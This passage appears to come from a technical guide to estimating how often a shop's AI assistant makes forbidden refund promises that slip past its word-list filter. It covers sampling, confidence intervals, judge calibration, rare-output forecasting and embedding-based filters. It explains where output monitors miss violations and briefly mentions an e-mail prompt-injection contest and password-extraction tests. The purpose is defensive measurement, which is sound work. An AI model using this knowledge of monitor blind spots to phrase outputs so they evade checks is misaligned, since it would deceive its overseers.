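*Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a separate exercise from 2008 in which teams could consult a lawyer about what counted as relevant. On the one request that all four teams attempted, one team had a recall of 62% and the other three were below 20%. Their precision ranged only from 71% to 81%, which was too similar to identify the team with the highest recall.

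### Measuring recall on a million replies

The remedy is to read a random sample of what the search or filter left out, which lawyers call *elusion sampling*. The *elusion rate* is the share of passed outputs that are violations. Suppose the shop's assistant has written 1,000,000 replies. The filter flagged 6,000 of them and passed the other 994,000. Staff read the flagged replies and found 3,600 violations.

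Before sampling, the shop has to finish its written guide to what counts as a violation and stop editing the word list. A program then draws 3,000 of the 994,000 replies that passed the filter, giving each the same chance. Picking replies that look suspicious, or only those that led to complaints, would invalidate the next steps.

Staff label each sampled reply by its meaning, with the customer's message beside it. Mixing in some blocked replies, without saying which they are, helps because readers who expect to find nothing may stop looking carefully. Blair and Maron similarly disguised their samples. Even trained readers make mistakes. In the 2008 TREC exercise, teams appealed 966 of about 13,500 labels, and the lawyers in charge overturned 762, or 79% of the appealed labels.

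Suppose the staff find 12 violations. The elusion rate is then 12/3,000, or 0.4%, which implies about 994,000 × 0.004 = 3,976 missed violations among all the replies that passed. Estimated recall is

3,600 / (3,600 + 3,976) = 47.5%,

so the list misses slightly more than half of all violations.

An elusion rate has to be compared with how common violations were to begin with, because even a useless filter has a low elusion rate when violations are rare. Here, about 0.76% of replies would have been violations with no filter, so an elusion rate of 0.4% means the list has roughly halved the share of violations among the replies it lets through.

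### How wide is the interval?

Each of the 12 violations represents about 331 replies, and another random sample might have contained 8 or 17. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.21% to 0.70%, or about 2,100 to 6,900 missed violations, which puts recall between 34% and 64%. At the lower limit, a sample would contain 12 or more violations only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would contain 12 or fewer equally rarely.

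The usual shortcut, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, gives 37% to 68%, and both limits are too high. Webber (2012) studied alternatives for legal search in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite for the finding that the shortcut is unreliable for recall. They prefer exact limits, which enclose the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires.

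The shop might also quote the wrong margin of error. Its estimate of the elusion rate is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but its estimate of recall only to within about 15. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors of legal search software for implying that a sample's margin of error applies to recall. It also objects to testing the software alone when a keyword search has already removed documents from the collection. The shop would make the same mistake if it used a word list to choose which replies a judge model reads, then tested only the judge. If the list passes 60% of violations to the judge, and the judge catches 95% of those, the system catches 57% overall.

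A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If staff read 12,000 passed replies and found 48 violations, the estimate would stay the same and the interval would be 41% to 55%. Reading more of the blocked replies helps much less, so staff time is better used on replies that passed. If staff had read only 500 of the 6,000 blocked replies and found 300 violations, the bottom of the range would fall only from 34% to about 32%. This uses a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari that combines a lower limit for the blocked replies with an upper limit for the passed ones.

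### When the sample contains no violations

If the 3,000 sampled replies contained no violations, the estimate of recall would be 100%, but the list could still be missing violations. If a share *e* of passed replies are violations, a random sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. That probability falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. By this *rule of three*, a sample of 3,000 replies with no violations puts the elusion rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. There could still be up to 994 missed violations, so the shop could claim only that recall is above about 78%.

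The next table shows how quickly that claim weakens as violations turn up. The last column gives the 95% lower confidence bound on recall. It is slightly higher than the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval because all of the 5% risk is on one side.

| Violations among 3,000 passed replies | Estimated recall | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% |
| 1 | 92% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 58% |
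| 6 | 64% | 48% |
| 12 | 48% | 36% |

To show that recall is above 90%, the shop would need to check about 7,400 passed replies and find no violations. For 95%, it would need about 15,700. A cleverer sampling plan can't reduce these numbers by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method for showing that a filter missed fewer than *m* items out of *N* needs a number of labels roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, even if it chooses each item based on the previous labels. For the 90% target, *m* is 400, and by their theorem a method that may wrongly certify a bad list 5% of the time and wrongly fail a perfect one 5% of the time needs at least about 2,200 labels on average.

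These guarantees hold only if the shop doesn't use the sample to improve the list. Suppose a developer reads the 12 missed violations, adds entries that catch all of them, and runs the new list on the same 3,000 replies. The new list misses nothing in the sample because its new entries were chosen to catch those 12. The shop therefore can't use the rule of three to infer high recall from this result, which is little evidence that the new entries catch the other 3,964. The shop can still use the 12 to improve the list if it then measures the new list on a fresh sample. It also needs a fresh sample when it changes the model, because the new model may word its promises differently.

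Even a fresh sample contains only some of the wordings that get past the list, but estimating their total number doesn't require seeing them all.

### Looking where violations are likely

Reading 3,000 replies to find 12 violations is inefficient. *Stratified sampling* divides the passed replies into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. A classifier can form the groups by scoring how likely each reply is to contain a promise, and it doesn't have to be very accurate.

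Suppose 14,000 of the 994,000 passed replies get a high score. Staff read 500 of these and find 125 violations, or 25%, which implies 3,500 in the whole group. They also read 2,500 of the 980,000 replies with a low score and find one violation, which implies 392 in that group. The total is 3,892 missed violations, and estimated recall is again 48%. Staff still read 3,000 replies in total, but the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 1,150 to about 480. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample.

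The weighting is essential because a violation in the high-score group represents 28 replies, while one in the low-score group represents 392. If the shop divided 126 violations by 3,000 replies, it would get an elusion rate of 4.2%, which is more than ten times too high.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-score group. One violation in 2,500 is consistent with anything from about 10 to about 2,200 in the whole group, so the standard error somewhat understates the uncertainty. Reading this group turns up few violations, but they are the promises that both the list and the classifier missed, which the shop knows least about. Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of their collection likely to contain relevant documents, because for most requests fewer than 2% of all documents were relevant. They could therefore give only a maximum for recall, and they thought they might have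 found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches had missed.

The TREC organisers handled this by giving every document in the pool of search results some chance of selection. They always judged the top five documents from each search. Any other document had a selection probability of 5/100,000 + *C*/rank, capped at 1, where rank is its best position in any search. They set *C* so that each assessor had about 500 documents to judge. Each judged document is then weighted by one divided by its selection probability. With *C* at 3, a relevant document at rank 50,000 would count as about 9,100 relevant documents.

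A few such documents can dominate an estimate. Oard and colleagues warn that estimates for single requests can be substantially wrong, and they trust averages over all requests more. The later TREC exercise also sampled documents that no team had submitted. Oard and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for this very large group vary more, but they consider sampling it better than ignoring it.

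A team that doesn't want to rely on the classifier still has to read thousands of low-score replies to prove that a list misses almost nothing. Stratified sampling helps most when the list misses a fair number of violations and the classifier can find many of them.

### Twelve mistakes by a judge model

A judge model could label the sample more cheaply than people. But when violations are this rare, it can flag more harmless replies than real violations. Two figures describe its errors. Its *sensitivity* is its own recall, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless replies it labels as harmless.

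Suppose a judge with a specificity of 99.5% checks the 3,000 passed replies and flags 12 as violations. If every reply were harmless, the judge would still flag about 15 of them (0.5% of 3,000), and it would flag 12 or fewer about a quarter of the time. All 12 could be mistakes, and the shop might conclude that its list misses half of all violations when it has missed none.

Having people read the 12 takes minutes and removes the judge's false alarms from the count. It doesn't recover violations the judge missed, but the shop can allow for those if it knows the judge's sensitivity. If people confirm all 12 and the sensitivity is 90%, the sample probably held about 13.3 violations, and estimated recall falls from 48% to 45%.

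### Correcting for the judge's errors

Nobody can check every positive if a judge labels all 994,000 passed replies. Rogan and Gladen, who worked on medical screening tests, published a correction for this problem in 1978. If the true violation rate is *t*, the judge's expected rate is

sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

The first part is the violations it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

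*t* = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and they estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set* that people have also labelled. They show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, the judge overstates any rate below about 4.8%. At the shop's true elusion rate of 0.4%, the measured rate would be 0.86%, and recall would appear to be 30% instead of 48%.

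*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed the results most where the judge found only about 5% to 8% of pairs similar, and by less than a percentage point where it found about 20%. The formula lowers a reported 5% to 2.1% and leaves a reported 20% at 20%.

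At the shop's much lower rates, the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flags five, for an estimated specificity of 99.5%. The 95% interval for its false alarm rate is about 0.16% to 1.17%. If the judge flags 0.4% of passed replies, the corrected rate at 99.5% specificity is slightly below zero, which the shop would have to treat as no misses. With a false alarm rate of 0.16%, the corrected rate is about 0.26%, and recall is about 58%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 100%, and this range doesn't yet account for sampling error in the judge's rate.

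More calibration labels would help, especially on harmless replies. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels between harmless replies and violations. For a judge like this one and a true elusion rate of 0.4%, the rule gives about 26 harmless replies for every violation.

Estimating the rate directly from those human labels may be better. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of labels to calibrate a judge that then reads an unlimited number of replies. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibrating it on a random sample gives the less variable estimate only if the true rate is far enough from 0% and 100%. By their formula, even for a judge that is right 99.5% of the time on both kinds of reply, the true rate must be at least about 0.5%, which is more than the shop's 0.4%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site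 where people vote on which of two models answered better, beat human labelling by this standard, though a judge did on an easier benchmark.

### Combining the judge with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources by subtracting the judge's error from its overall rate. The judge labels every passed reply, people label a random sample, and the shop measures the error as the judge's rate minus the human rate on that sample. Suppose the judge flags 8,500 of the 994,000 passed replies, or 0.855%. In a sample of 3,000, people find 12 violations (0.4%) and the judge flags 26 replies (0.867%), so the judge's rate is 0.467 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 0.855% gives 0.388%, or about 3,860 missed violations.

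This basic version would make the shop's estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Suppose the judge's 26 flags include 11 of the 12 violations and 15 harmless replies. The judge and the staff then disagree on 16 replies, and measuring a disagreement that common introduces more sampling error than counting 12 violations does. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight:

human rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all passed replies − judge's rate in the sample).

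Setting the weight *w* to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight for these figures is about 0.42, which makes the interval about a fifth narrower than the one from the human sample alone. A more accurate judge would narrow it further.

Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these methods, and that its results favour PPI++ over the Rogan–Gladen correction for precision. But Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when violations are more common in the calibration set than in real traffic, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference doesn't, so the shop has to take its human labels from a random sample of the replies that passed, or weight them as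 in stratified sampling.

That condition is a problem for the shop, because its largest collection of confirmed violations is the 3,600 that the list caught, all of which contain a listed word. A judge may recognise "I promise you a refund" nearly every time but often miss "The £60 is on its way to your card". In that case, calibrating the judge on the blocked replies would lead the shop to overestimate the judge's sensitivity on the replies that passed, and so underestimate how many violations the list misses. The calibration set needs violations without listed words, such as those that staff find in the high-score group.

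The judge's error rates can also differ between models' replies. Fiedler tested judges on answers to exam questions by two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any calibration error.

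In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models made the better model appear worse, and the interval excluded the true value. A shop that wants to know whether its list misses more promises from a new assistant than from the old one should therefore calibrate the judge separately on each assistant's replies.

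## How can wordings that no test has shown be allowed for?

Even if the developers list every wording they find in a random sample of replies that the filter passed, the assistant may still use one that nobody has seen. Estimating how often that will happen means extrapolating from the wordings already seen, and the methods differ in the assumptions they require about the unseen ones.

### Testing on held-out wordings

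Suppose the developers find 200 promises in random samples of the assistant's replies and write an entry for every wording. The new list will catch all 200, but as with the 12 missed violations earlier, that is little evidence that it will catch the next promise. The developers therefore have to set some promises aside and not look at them while they write the entries.

A random split is the easiest way to do this, but it overstates how well the list catches new wordings. If the assistant often writes "The £60 will be on your card by Friday" with other amounts and days, some of these sentences end up in each half, and a pattern based on one half catches those in the other.

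A harder test holds out a whole family of wordings. The developers could set aside every promise that only implies a payment, write the list from the rest, and run it on the promises they set aside. They can repeat this for each family to see how the list does on kinds of wording they didn't think of. They can also hold out replies by date, model or language, for example by writing the list from spring's replies and testing it on summer's. *Multilingual HateCheck* matches its tests in each language to the English original, so a developer can check whether a filter's weakness in one language recurs in another.

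Held-out data stops being a fair test once developers adjust their method to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, developed their methods on four kinds of input and ran them on another four only after development was finished. The results were similar on both halves, which is much better evidence that the methods work on new kinds of input than a good score on the first four.

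### Building a paraphrase test set

A shop with too few real promises to hold out whole families can reword the promises it has. It should start with promises that people have confirmed, including some that got past the filter, each paired with the customer's message. A language model rewords each promise in several specified ways, and a second check discards rewordings that no longer promise a payment.

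*GPT-HateCheck* (2024) describes a test set of this kind for hate speech. A GPT model wrote sentences for HateCheck's categories, and an entailment test discarded those that didn't fit. When asked to negate a hateful statement, for instance, the model wrote "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered", which is harmless but doesn't negate a hateful statement. Sentences in the subtler categories passed the test least often, so a generated set can contain too few of them. The shop should set a required number of sentences for each kind of rewording and have people write any that the model can't.

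The table gives invented results for a test set with equal numbers of five kinds.

| How the promise is worded | List's recall | Share of test set | Share of promises in ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence structure, listed word kept | 100% | 20% | 55% |
| Synonym for the listed word | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary words only | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Payment implied | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Short answer to the customer's question | 0% | 20% | 6% |

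The list's recall is 23% on the whole test set but 58% in ordinary replies, where most promises still contain a listed word. Recall for each kind of reply is therefore more useful than the overall score, and the shop can reweight it by each kind's share of a random sample.

The set also needs harmless replies, such as reworded refusals to promise. One version of the DynaHate classifier from Vidgen and colleagues caught 91% of HateCheck's hateful entries but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the previous version did.

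Generated paraphrases can differ from what the assistant writes in use. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) reports that models sometimes added random characters to the end of the test sentences they wrote. When the researchers made a separate test of this pattern, two toxicity detectors classified fewer than 6% of the sentences correctly. A paraphrasing model also has its own habitual phrases, and it may refuse the task. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wanted 25 rewordings of each of 313 harmful requests. They chose xAI's Grok-3 because it refused less often than comparable models, but it still wouldn't reword four requests about biosecurity.

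Angell and colleagues reworded requests instead of replies, and the shop could usefully do the same. Their rewordings weren't meant to trick anyone, but they often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would reply harmfully was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. If the shop rewords its customers' questions and has the assistant answer the new versions, it gets promises in the assistant's own wording, including some that the original questions would almost never have produced.

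### The Good–Turing estimate

Any test set contains only wordings that some person or model has produced. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the probability that the next violation will have a wording absent from the sample. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The estimate is the number of wordings that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of violations in it. If 70 of the shop's 200 promises have wordings that appear only once, the estimate is 70/200, or 35%.

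This works because any of the 200 promises can be removed and treated as the next to arrive. A list of the exact wordings of the other 199 would miss the removed promise only if its wording appears nowhere else in the sample. That is true of 70 of the 200, so such a list would miss 35% of promises removed this way. The list that caught all 200 therefore has an expected recall of about 65% on new promises.

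The 35% is a share of violations. If 0.76% of all replies are violations, as in the earlier example of a million replies, about one reply in 380 will break the rule in a new wording. The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen wordings, but that number would be less useful. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that ten software defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

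They recommend the estimate as a cautious upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for any distribution of wordings. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

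1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of violations. For 200 violations that is 36 percentage points, which is too wide to help the shop, and for 10,000 it is 5. The typical error is much smaller, at roughly √(*s* + 2*d*)/*n*, where *s* wordings appear once and *d* appear twice. If 20 wordings appear twice, the shop's 35% has a typical error of about 5 points.

A team that recalculates its estimate after every batch and stops when it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an upper bound that holds at all steps simultaneously, so developers can check it as often as they like. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and tighter even than one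 valid for only a single check.

### What counts as the same wording?

The 35% estimate depends on how the shop groups its 200 promises. If any difference in characters counts as a new wording, nearly all may be unique, and the estimate is close to 100%. If differences in amounts, names and dates are ignored, perhaps 70 are unique, which gives the 35%. Grouping by main verb might leave ten unique, for an estimate of 5%. Grouping by meaning puts all 200 in one class, so none is unique and the estimate is zero.

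*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the method to the conditions that deployed machine learning systems encounter, and compares these classes to species in ecology. Finer classes capture more of the differences that matter, but each has fewer examples. The paper therefore estimates how often a system will encounter classes with too few examples, as well as classes with none.

For a word list, it makes sense to treat two wordings as the same if one entry would catch both. Li and colleagues allow such a definition, in which a failure counts as new if no fix for an earlier failure would have prevented it. The shop would then remove each promise in turn and check whether a list based on the other 199 would catch it. One condition is that a longer history can't make a familiar failure new again. If the developers later delete an entry because it causes false alarms, the wordings it caught become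 gaps again, and the old estimate no longer applies.

The 200 promises also have to be a random sample of all promises. If they came from the log of blocked replies, the estimate would apply only to promises that the list already catches.

### Two detectors and their overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many software faults or relevant academic articles exist. The shop can apply it using two detectors.

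Say a judge model finds 80 promises in a set of replies, a trained classifier finds 50, and 20 are in both groups. People have confirmed them all. The judge found 20 of the classifier's 50, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the promises, there are 80/0.4 = 200. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives

(80 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 196.

Of the 110 different promises the detectors found, the judge alone found 60, the classifier alone found 30, and both found 20. These three counts are enough to estimate that about 86 more promises remain unfound, assuming the detectors work independently. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains this assumption for two inspectors.

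Two detectors rarely find promises independently, because a promise that is obvious to one is usually obvious to the other. Suppose there are 200 promises, 100 plain and 100 obscure. The judge finds 70 of the plain ones and 10 of the obscure ones, while the classifier finds 40 and 10, for totals of 80 and 50. Even if the detectors are independent within each group, both will find about 28 of the same plain promises and one of the same obscure ones. The overlap is then 29, instead of the 20 expected if they were independent across all 200, and Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 137 promises instead of the actual 200.

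The error can be much larger. If the replies also contain 200 promises such as "Yes, definitely", and neither detector reads the customer's question, both will miss all of them. The three counts won't change, so the first estimate will stay at 196 when the true total is about 400.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language-model judges assess 84 items that one model had got wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation is that the wording of the criterion pointed clearly to an answer that the human label contradicted, so every model made the same error. Two judges with the same definition of a promise could easily share errors in this way.

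Detectors with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. A classifier trained only on replies that pass the word list would find few of the promises that the list finds, and dividing by such a small overlap inflates the total. The proof by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also applies here, since nobody has read the replies that neither detector flagged, and capture–recapture relies on an assumption instead. The shop should treat a high total from two similar detectors as a warning but take little reassurance from a low one.

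### Forecasting the worst question

Some questions are far more likely than others to produce a promise, and a small test may not include the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. They measure the probability *p* that each prompt produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is often nearly linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

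Suppose, for example, that one question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing an unlisted promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between these points, −ln *p*, where *p* is the chance, falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the straight line through them is extended, −ln *p* falls by the same factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the worst question in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

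Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Anthropic's models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were much larger, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

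Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so they left out its paraphrases. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though a keyword search still misses some wordings.

The sample and the simulated deployment came from the same source, and the method is less reliable when the sample lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word on a public blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also had a model guard a password against prompts designed to extract it. When the sample contained only the mildest family of prompts, the squared forecast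 error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

### Outputs too rare to sample

These forecasts need a probability for each prompt, and ordinary sampling takes many samples to estimate a small probability. Angell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 requests. When the model picked the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

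*Importance sampling* needs fewer samples because it draws from an altered model that produces the rare output more often. Each output is weighted by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered assistant writes a particular promise 10% of the time and the real one 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a promise. Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering them towards unsafe replies, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, or about 500 for a probability near one in 10,000.

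*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains the altered model instead, and reports estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion. In one test, the event was a given token appearing in GPT-2's output. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that training can concentrate the altered model on the easiest ways to produce an event. If an altered assistant used the word "refund" in nearly all its promises, few of them would be promises that the shop's list misses, and the estimate would usually be too low.

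Wu and Hilton studied a narrower problem, estimating how often random inputs make a given token a small model's most probable next token. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often put the probability of the rarest tokens at zero, while the main activation method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. A shop that mainly worries about its filter missing promises might prefer the overestimates.

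As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. To estimate how likely the model is to express a meaning, the shop needs a judge that recognises that meaning in any wording, and a promise the judge doesn't recognise adds nothing to the estimate. The shop also needs access to the model's probabilities and usually its internals, which many hosted models don't provide.

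### When to measure again

Each of these estimates describes one assistant, one list and one set of users. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call theirs a snapshot of the software's current state, and the basic bound from Li and colleagues assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same.

A change to the list is the easiest to deal with. If the filter only suppresses finished replies, the assistant writes the same replies as before, and the developers can test the new list on labelled replies they didn't use to write it. If the list also controls token masking, changing it changes what the assistant writes, so they need a new sample of replies.

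A new model version or system prompt can change the wordings, as when newer models stopped apologising in their refusals. The shop can keep its paraphrase test set, but it has to measure again how common each kind of wording is. If the provider can update the model without notice, the shop should also send the model a fixed set of questions regularly and compare the answers.

New users ask different questions, or word the same ones differently. If the shop knows its list's recall for each kind of question, it can reweight those figures for a new mix of questions. Li and colleagues extend their bound to known differences of this sort. But reweighting can't cover a kind of question missing from the old sample, such as one about a product the shop has just started selling.

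Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment as real prompts come in. The shop can also watch how often its filter blocks a reply. A sudden fall could mean that replies contain fewer promises, or just that the promises are worded in new ways the filter misses, so it is a reason to read a new random sample of passed replies.

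## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

Once the shop knows roughly how many promises its list misses, it can lengthen the list, compare each reply with known promises, or use another model to classify the reply by meaning. It can also change how it issues refunds, so that less depends on what the assistant writes. Methods based on meaning generally catch more than longer lists, but they cost more to run, and some still depend heavily on particular words.

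### Longer lists

A long word list can greatly reduce toxicity in the output of a model that swears constantly. Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, tested this on NSFW-3B, a small open model that its developers had trained to use obscene language. They split a public list of 254 toxic words into 404 tokens and deleted those tokens from the model's vocabulary, which has the same effect as masking them. GPT-4 then scored the model's chat replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.89 to 0.66 with a quarter of the tokens deleted, and to 0.13 with all of them deleted. Redrawing worked poorly on this model, with more than 80% of the replies still toxic after three attempts.

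The toxicity score overstates how well the list works, though, because Lu and Lam told GPT-4 to treat dirty words as toxic even when nobody meant any harm by them. The score therefore largely measured vocabulary. The list covered only 72% of the toxic words the model produced, yet toxicity fell by 85%, probably because deleting pieces of words also disabled some unlisted ones. Harmless words lost pieces too. On Llama 3.1, which scored zero for toxicity from the start, the deletions lowered the BLEU score against reference replies from 53.7 to 49.7 out of 100 on one version of the test set but left it almost unchanged on another. To limit the damage, Lu and Lam suggest removing from the list any word that shares a token with a whitelisted word.

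Developers can also ask a language model for more entries, as Lu and Lam did, but the lists omit many synonyms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave open models a meaning and an example sentence and asked for every English word that could express it. Qwen2.5 models found between 23% and 58% of the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, and the larger models found more. The models did better when they judged one candidate word at a time, with F1 scores of up to 0.79 compared with at most 0.25 for the lists. WordNet's omissions exaggerate this difference.

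Having a language model review the finished list is of limited help. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models in these tests answered without a reasoning step, and nobody has yet tested whether reasoning would produce fuller lists of synonyms. For now, asking a language model whether a particular reply makes a promise is probably more useful to a developer than asking it to list all the words a promise might contain.

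A third source of entries is an *embedding*, a row of numbers that represents a word or text, computed so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual method adds the words whose embeddings are closest to those already listed. *LGDE* (Schindler, Jha and colleagues, 2024) also follows chains of neighbours, so a word can qualify because it is close to a word that is close to a listed one. This method found more useful keywords for hate speech than direct neighbours did. At the shop, such a chain might lead from "refund" through "reimburse" to "make good", but also through "credit" to "credit card".

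One ambiguous entry can swamp the matches from all the others. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found 5,895 tweets containing "smack", a slang word for heroin, in a 1% sample of one month's Twitter traffic, but only 28 were clearly about opioids. Adding "smack" to a list would bring in about 210 irrelevant tweets for every relevant one, and leaving it out would lose all 28.

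### Similarity to forbidden examples

Embeddings can also replace word matching. In the usual design, the developer stores forbidden sentences and chooses a distance threshold, and the filter blocks any new sentence whose embedding is closer than the threshold to that of a stored sentence. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a contest in attacking an e-mail assistant, describes this design. The shop could store "I promise you a full refund" and hope to catch "You'll get all your money back".

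A single threshold may be too strict for one sentence and too loose for another, so *LLMail-Inject* sets a separate threshold for each stored sentence. It generates paraphrases of the sentence and chooses a threshold that nearly all of them meet. This guarantees a limit, such as 5%, on the share of new paraphrases missed, provided they come from the same generator. The guarantee doesn't cover the shop's assistant, which may word promises in ways the generator wouldn't.

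In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested synonyms separately. Their filter checks prompts for image generators, not model outputs. They wrote harmful prompts around concepts such as "murder", then made a second set that replaced each concept with a synonym. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly, for concepts not used in training. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%.

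| Method | Prompt names the listed concept | Prompt uses a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Two ready-made similarity measures | 67.2% and 73.9% | 57.2% and 59.4% |
| Language model as judge | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% |

The word list was the most accurate method when the prompt named the concept, but no better than chance when it didn't. The ready-made measures were disappointing on synonyms because the other words in a prompt also affect its embedding. Latent Guard adds a small trained layer that gives more weight to the words related to the forbidden concept. Liu and colleagues trained it on pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Leaving out the harmless half of each pair lowered the filter's chance of scoring a harmful synonym prompt above a harmless one from 91% to 61%.

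The shop would need similar pairs, because "I can promise you a refund" and "I can't promise you a refund" have nearly the same words but opposite consequences. It would also need to test whole new sentences, since the synonym test replaced only the concept. Latent Guard's accuracy was 79% and 70% on two collections of prompts from other researchers.

This kind of filter is fast. Latent Guard took about 1 millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model, and a developer can add a concept without retraining Latent Guard. That time excludes computing the prompt's embedding, which the image generator does anyway. The shop would have to run an extra model to compute embeddings, but a small one may be enough. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses one with 33 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than a typical 7-billion-parameter judge.

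### Classifiers and judges that read a policy

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several, including its own, which reasons without writing the reasoning out. The F1 scores below are out of 100.

| Guard model | F1 on users' requests | Delay |
|---|---|---|
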